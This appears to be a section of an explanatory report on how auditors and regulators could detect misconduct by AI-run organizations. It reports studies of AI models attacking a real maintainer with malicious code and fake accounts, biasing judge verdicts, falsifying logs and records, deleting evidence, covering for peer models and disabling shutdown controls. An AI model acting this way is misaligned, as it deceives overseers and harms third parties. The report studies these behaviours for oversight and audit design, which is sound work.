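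In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The fake accounts were plainly deceptive, but Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it really believed this, it had mistaken a real setting for a simulation. After its first investigation, UK AISI couldn't say when the model had understood that its actions were real.

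Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to find out by replaying the incident with changed facts:

1. They took the record of the task up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and condensed it into a summary. Agents routinely continue long tasks from such summaries.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.
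3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access invented the responses to its actions.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the exercise allowed it.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would do harm and was off limits. But with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

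Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. This result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct.

This resembles the gap between what a greenwashing company says and what it does. An auditor who interviewed Mythos 5 would have heard a sensible answer about the attack and could have misjudged what it would do.

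The researchers also identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument in the model's excuses, all of which favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning". Like the readings just under the limit in Gujarat, it is suspicious because honest mistakes should go in both directions.

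A model might assume out of habit that what it meets in a hacking exercise is simulated, because most of it really is. That would be a more innocent explanation for some of this, but it doesn't explain well why Mythos 5 kept attacking when it could correctly say that a real person would be hurt.

Excuses of this kind can also mislead a monitor that reads a model's reasoning. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that models' visible reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what the models do.

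### What a replay can't show

A replay lets researchers run the same situation repeatedly, changing one fact at a time to see whether it affects the model's behavior. The original incident couldn't show this because it happened only once. Replays also let researchers compare several models in the same situation, which is fairer than comparing separate incidents.

But the replay was a simulation, so when a model said the maintainer wasn't real, it was right, although the same statement had been false in July. The replay therefore can't establish what Mythos 5 took to be true during the original attack. It also can't show how often a public version of the model would attack someone, because the cyber safeguards were off in the replay too.

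Good behavior is especially hard to interpret. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't attack in the analyzed runs, but it also wrote more often that someone might be testing it. It may have better judgment than the older models or be better at recognizing a test, and the replay can't fully separate these explanations.

Bad behavior is more informative. Some models say they are in a simulation even when they are doing real work, so an attack by a model that says this could still do real harm. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

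### Training models to confess

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to finish a task and then, on request, write a separate account of whether it had followed its instructions.

One grader scored the answer as usual. Another scored the confession only for honesty, and the confession could not affect the answer's score. A model that cheated on a task could therefore keep its reward for the answer and earn a second one by admitting that it cheated.

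In confession training, the model gains nothing by hiding a cheat, so *G*, the gain from a false report that makes greenwashing attractive, is zero. Even a small chance that the grader will notice a false report then makes honesty the better choice, as long as the grader doesn't mark down true confessions. Vanguard, by contrast, still had to pay most of the normal penalty after it reported itself.

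The researchers tested the model in situations designed to provoke misconduct, such as cheating on tests, disobeying instructions and inventing facts. On average, it misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. Because that total includes cases in which the model behaved well, the share of misconduct it failed to confess may be much higher. If it misbehaved in 20 percent of cases, for example, it hid or overlooked 22 percent of its misconduct.

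Training made the confessions only modestly more honest. Confessions also miss errors that the model doesn't detect, such as an invented fact that it treats as true. They are better suited to catching overstatement and deception, where the model has the correct information.

The method depends on keeping the two rewards separate. If a company discarded all work that came with a confession and trained its next model on the rest, it would select for agents that confess less.

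## Which detection methods carry over to AI-run organizations

A developer can train a model to confess because it controls the model's rewards, but a regulator has no such control over a company and depends on outside evidence or an insider who will talk. The table gives a judgment on whether an AI-run organization would meet the conditions under which each method exposed human-run firms. The evidence on AI still comes mostly from tests.

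| Method | Condition for it to work | Would an AI-run organization meet it? | What would have to change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent measurement | Outsiders can observe the conduct or its effects | Yes for smoke and waste, often not for work on computers | Banks, customers and websites keep records that auditors can collect |
| Unannounced rechecks | Nobody can predict which reports inspectors will pick | Yes, with a late random draw | Inspectors draw the sample after the reports are in |
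| Auditors the organization can't choose | An outsider assigns and pays them, and someone checks their work | Not under current arrangements | A regulator assigns them, and they don't depend on the organization's own AI |
| Comparing claims with records | Someone other than the claimant writes the records | Rarely | An outsider keeps a second record |
| Insider reports | An insider knows, has somewhere to report and is willing to | Agents know, but the rest is doubtful | Developers train agents to report and give them a channel |
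| Text analysis | False text contradicts other text or reads differently | Less than human firms do | Regulators use it only to choose what to recheck |
| Ratings | Scores depend on conduct | No, if the scores rest on disclosure | Agencies score measurements and recheck results |

### Conduct that leaves no smoke

A power plant under AI management would emit the same gases as any other, and a satellite or a portable exhaust analyzer would measure them equally well. These methods would also have the same weaknesses. A company in Texas allegedly used live readings to keep pollution low at a nearby monitor, and AI agents could do that around the clock.

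Much of the work agents do produces no physical emissions for outsiders to measure. An agent that refuses valid refunds or invents a research result mostly changes data, often on the organization's own computers. But when an agent's conduct harms outsiders, at least one of them usually has a record of it. A customer has a bank statement, a supplier has the emails, and the Philadelphia police had Claude's false tip. Collecting such records is a form of independent measurement.

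This doesn't help detect conduct that stays inside the organization, such as skipping a safety test or reporting only the best of ten runs. To detect that, an auditor needs to repeat the work or see a trustworthy record of it.

### How many reports to recheck

Suppose an organization files 1,000 reports and 5 percent of them are false. Inspectors pick *n* reports at random and recheck them. If *q* is the share of reports that are false and *s* is the share of falsehoods that a recheck spots, the chance of finding at least one false report is about:

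1 − (1 − *qs*)ⁿ

| Rechecks | Share of falsehoods each recheck spots | Chance of finding at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | All | 64% |
| 60 | All | 95% |
| 60 | Half | 78% |
| 60, all predicted by the organization | Any | Can fall to 0% |

The last row describes how the backchecks in Gujarat could have failed. If an organization knows which 60 reports the inspectors will check, it can make those accurate and put its 50 false ones among the rest.

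Finding one false report is also much easier than finding most of them. Sixty perfect rechecks find three of the 50 false reports on average, a detection rate of 6 percent. The deterrence condition would then require a penalty for each false report of about 17 times the gain. But if one discovery leads inspectors to recheck all 1,000 reports, the chance of finding any particular false report rises to about 95 percent. Rechecking everything would be expensive for factory chimneys but might cost very little for calculations on a computer, which is an advantage of checking AI.

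Some reports could still be false even if inspectors find no false ones in their sample. If they recheck 60 reports with a method that never misses a false one and find none, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of all the reports are false. They would need about 300 such rechecks, all clean, to be equally confident that fewer than 1 percent are false.

False reports may come in clusters, because agents copy one another. In Vaid's networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. If all 50 false reports come from one of 20 departments, inspectors who save effort by checking a single random department have a 5 percent chance of picking the right one, however many of its reports they read. Sampling from the full list of reports avoids this problem. Once inspectors find a false report, the same department is the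 obvious place to look next.

Inspectors should draw the sample after the organization has filed its reports and can no longer change the data behind them, so that the organization can't predict what will be checked. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes software that can help secure the data. It seals the record of an agent's whole session and adds a trusted timestamp, so that later changes can be detected.

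Inspectors can also run a copy of the agent on the same task, as in the replay experiments. This check isn't possible with a human accountant. However, the copy may repeat the original's honest mistakes, and it may behave better if it recognizes that it is being tested. Checking the result against outside facts avoids both problems.

### Auditors that run on AI

Gujarat's auditors reported more truthfully when they were randomly assigned, paid centrally and had their work rechecked, but Chinese cities won over assigned monitors by giving them other business. Neither result depended on who ran the audited organization. An AI-run organization that chose and paid its own auditor, as the White House accord apparently allows, would create the same conflict of interest.

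No team of people can read hundreds of millions of transcripts, so auditors will use models to read them. This creates a new conflict of interest, because a model may have its own stake in the verdict. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges transcripts in which a Claude model refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an instruction to help with mass surveillance. The judges only had to say whether the model had followed the instruction, but they were also told that a "non-compliant" verdict would be used to train such behavior out of future models.

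Five Claude judges gave the wrong verdict in 62 to 86 percent of cases, compared with 1 to 14 percent for four judges from other developers. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, so that a "compliant" verdict would discourage the behavior, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74 to 3 percent. The transcripts were the same, so the judge was evidently reacting to the stated consequence of its verdict.

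The researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models were likely to approve of, so the comparison doesn't show that other developers' models make better judges. Those models might be too lenient in other cases. The comparison does suggest that an auditor should avoid using closely related models to judge a model, and should not tell the judge the consequences of its verdict. A stricter definition of compliance cut the Claude judges' errors to between 7 and 23 percent, although several then often declined to give a verdict. The auditor should also mix in transcripts with known answers, which would work like backchecks.

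### Logs and who writes them

Human firms keep incomplete records, and nobody transcribes the conversation in which a manager decides to misstate a figure. An AI agent's messages and actions pass through software that could save them all, so an auditor might compare every claim with a full record of the work. However, the organization being audited may produce that record itself, which would make it a weaker check.

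The software that runs an agent and passes messages between the model and its tools usually writes the record of what the agent did. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 widely available frameworks for running agents and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting that software.

Tamper-evident logs can reveal later changes to a record, but not that the record was false from the start. Each entry includes a code computed from the previous entry, so changing or deleting one later breaks the chain. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), such a log, protected by a secret key, exposed all 500 simulated attempts to alter it by an attacker without the key. But an organization that keeps its own log can write a false entry and compute a valid code for it. Dai and colleagues made one program do this in 28 runs. It left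 out the model's reply in half of them and invented a sentence in the other half, and its chain passed the check every time.

Their remedy is a second record that the software can't write to:

1. A relay between the software and the model copies every request and reply.
2. A separate process logs each program that starts and each file that changes.
3. A script compares this copy with the agent's own record. Anything missing from the agent's record is an omission, and anything found only there is probably an invention or a rewrite.

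This exposed all 28 false records. In a later test, with the rules fixed in advance, it exposed 64 of 66 altered records and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered ones. Readers without a second record did much worse. On another set of altered records, the best AI reader noticed about half of the changes and a panel of people noticed 37 percent.

The tasks lasted seven minutes at most. The method also assumes that the system's operator is honest, but the operator of an AI-run organization may have a reason to lie. Dai and colleagues partly addressed this by obtaining the model provider's own copies of 708 model calls, which matched the second record exactly. An AI company that runs its own models has no separate provider, so an outside body would have to hold the copies.

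### Claims that records can settle

Even with a perfect log, no one can tell whether a vague claim is true. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a firm that says "a person approves every external email". To make this claim checkable, the firm must specify its approval policy, the emails and dates covered, the records needed and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict.

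If the log of approvals is complete, one genuine email without an approval refutes the claim. Supporting the claim is much harder, because the auditor must account for every email. If the agent's log lists three emails and the firm's mail server shows four, a valid seal on the agent's log proves nothing about the fourth. If a necessary record is missing and nothing else refutes the claim, Zhao's verdict is "undecidable".

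That is the right conclusion about the facts, but it gives an organization a reason to lose any record it expects to refute its claim. EPA's missing-data rule for power plants removes most of that incentive by filling gaps with high readings. A regulator of AI agents could similarly treat a missing approval record as a refusal, unless the organization had other proof of the approval.

European law is moving in that direction for people who suffer damage. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI. If a claimant shows damage and the defendant withholds technical evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes the product was defective. Member states must put the directive into national law by December 2026.

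The EU AI Act will also require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. This requirement takes effect on December 2, 2027 for some uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Zhao points out that the law doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

A strict rule on missing records would sometimes punish accidents. Dai and colleagues found misleading gaps or additions in 33 of 365 records that nobody had altered. Nearly all came from one program, which rejected some of the model's replies without recording them. A penalty would at least give that program's developers a reason to fix it.

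### AI agents as insiders

Employees who expose fraud know about it, have somewhere to take the evidence and are willing to take a risk. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, recommend rewards, protection and anonymous reporting to encourage them. AI agents could be even better informed than employees, because an agent that keeps the accounts reads all of them. *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that as agents take over the research at AI companies, people there may lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice misconduct.

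The main weakness of relying on AI agents to report wrongdoing is that they may be unwilling to do it. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) put 16 models in charge of monitoring messages at a fictional company. An employee who had found evidence of fraud confronted the chief executive, then sent a message saying he was bleeding in the basement. The chief executive told the agent to delete the employee's messages. Agents deleted evidence in 105 of 160 runs and tried to get help in 16, including all ten GPT-5.2 runs.

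The instructions told the agents to obey the chief executive and protect profits, which pushed them toward the cover-up. The agents also had no direct way to contact the police. Several of the models were already old, so the overall rate is a poor guide to current models.

Eleven of the 16 models either deleted evidence in all ten runs or never did. This supports the worry that identical copies of a model will all stay silent for the same reason. If ten employees each have an independent 10 percent chance of reporting a fraud, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will, but the chance stays at 10 percent for ten copies of a model that always make the same choice. The other five models varied between runs, so copies do not always act alike. Running several different models would probably help.

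Agents may also cover for one another. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, all eight models tested acted to protect another model without being told to. Their methods included introducing errors into their answers and disabling shutdown controls. An AI auditor might likewise protect the agents it audits.

It could also be useful that the copies are alike. Before an organization puts thousands of copies of a model to work, regulators can stage a hundred frauds to see whether the model would report them, which they can't do with a particular accountant. The results would be reliable only to the extent that the model couldn't tell it was being tested.

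Whether agents report hidden messages also depends heavily on their instructions. In *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?*, Guey, Jahangir and colleagues (2026) had agents look up records containing messages to another AI, such as a request to cancel a booking and hide the change. When the user had asked to hear about such messages, agents reported 127 of 128 harmful ones written in plain English. Without that request, they identified 16 of 128 as messages to another AI. When the messages were in a simple cipher, agents reported only 70 of 128 even with the request, partly because some sessions failed.

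These agents reported to their own user. In an AI-run organization, that user might be another agent or the wrongdoer, and then outsiders would hear nothing. Developers currently discourage agents from reporting to anyone else. OpenAI's rules forbid its models from whistleblowing on their own initiative, and Anthropic's also call for refusing or raising concerns instead. In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, a founder tried to hide a payment to himself while closing his company. Agents helped falsify the records in anywhere from none to all of 20 runs, depending on the model. In a few runs, agents warned the victims without permission.

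Caution about letting agents report wrongdoing is reasonable, because an agent may misunderstand what it sees and leak private information about an innocent person. But an agent's refusal to take part doesn't expose wrongdoing if only the wrongdoer sees it. *AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes official reporting channels and training in when to use them. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests paying agents a bounty for reports that an overseer confirms. The bounty is untested, and a company would have little reason to adopt either proposal voluntarily. It could also sabotage a channel it controlled, so reports would need to reach someone outside the company.

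### Cheap text and the ratings built on it

Text analysis works best when a careless company contradicts itself, but a group of agents could check all its documents against each other before publishing any. Regulators can also use AI to read more documents, but that helps less if the false ones are consistent.

AI readers also overestimate how much support they have found. Dai and colleagues asked three models which of their evidence rested on something other than the agent's own words. The models overstated the share by 18 to 55 percentage points.

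ESG ratings have a similar problem. Rating agencies gave companies credit for policies they could write without changing their conduct, and AI agents can write a policy for every criterion with almost no effort. Both methods are still useful for deciding where to send inspectors, because a mistake at that stage can waste an inspection but doesn't clear any organization. Inspectors should also choose some cases at random, because otherwise an organization could avoid inspection by learning to look good on these measures.

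### Shame, fines and prison

Someone might object that these methods worked on firms made of people, while a model has no career, family or freedom to lose.

Some experiments suggest that punishment may not deter AI agents. In *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a simulated society of AI agents punished rule-breakers, and one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions but carried on. It had been instructed to create conflict, though, so its behavior is weak evidence about ordinary agents. In the cooperation game in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), letting players punish one another raised people's eventual contributions by about 12 tokens but slightly lowered those of AI agents.

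The threat of scrutiny can also backfire. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave 420 teams of agents coding tasks they could not complete honestly. Telling teams that an auditor read their chat doubled the amount of prohibited discussion. A good example worked better. When a teammate said it had reported the problem, 56 percent of agents cheated, compared with 63 percent when the teammate said nothing.

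The objection applies strongly to insider reports and to punishing agents, but only weakly to measurement, random rechecks and outside records, because these expose a false report whether or not anyone is ashamed of it. Penalties can still work if they fall on the people and companies that own the agents and set their targets. An organization that optimizes a score might even respond to fines more reliably than a human firm, if that score includes the expected penalty.

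Courts must then decide who is responsible for what an AI agent did. Agency law often holds employers or clients responsible for people who act on their behalf. But *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that this law assumes those people have consented to act under the employer's or client's control, and software doesn't give that consent. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviews proposals to hold developers and users jointly responsible, or to impose strict liability, which makes them pay for harm without proof of fault.

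Strict liability suits this problem well because it doesn't require proof of purpose. The diesel litigation in London showed how hard it is to prove the purpose of software, and an agent's purpose may be even harder to prove. Strict liability would also stop owners from escaping blame by delegating misconduct to AI. Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, in *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, cite experiments suggesting that people request profitable misconduct more often from AI agents than from human ones, and that AI agents comply more often.

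*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that liability for people will often be insufficient, because capable agents may cause harm without asking or telling anyone. The law would then have to penalize the agents themselves by obstructing their goals, which requires telling one agent from another. Penalizing agents is much less practical today than fining an owner. But an AI-run organization with no staff, few assets and no reputation could shut down instead of paying a fine. Compulsory insurance or a deposit would ensure that some money was available to pay it.

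### Lessons from the cases that came to light

The other main objection, that known cases may be a poor guide to hidden ones, seriously weakens some of the evidence. Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers all spoke up, so we can't tell from them how many people in similar positions kept quiet. Volkswagen's software and DWS's advertising may have become known because they were unusually easy to expose.

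Other studies didn't select their cases because of a scandal. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned plants to audit rules, and Vaid and Ozer and colleagues randomly assigned agents to conditions. The collapse of Arthur Andersen put its clients under scrutiny whether or not anyone suspected them. Dai and colleagues checked all 365 records and found 33 misleading, so 33 in 365 is the actual rate for those programs and tasks.

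The conclusions that carry over best to AI-run organizations are therefore those about who chooses the auditor, who writes the record and whether anyone can predict the check. Estimates of who usually exposes fraud carry over less reliably, and there is no good estimate of how often false reports by AI agents are detected.

Auditors could start to measure that rate by planting false reports, a kind of test Zhao proposes. Some of the planted reports should come from someone actively trying to get them past the check. When Dai and colleagues gave a model their comparison rules and asked it to get fabrications past them, all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the record succeeded. After the researchers changed one line of the comparison script, it caught all 50 attempts in the next round.

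Rechecking reports can't reveal a falsehood that nobody has thought to look for. In the recheck formula, *s* is then zero, so the chance of finding the falsehood is also zero, whether inspectors check 60 reports or all 1,000. Checks on carbon offsets have a similar weakness, since no inspector can observe what would have happened without the project.
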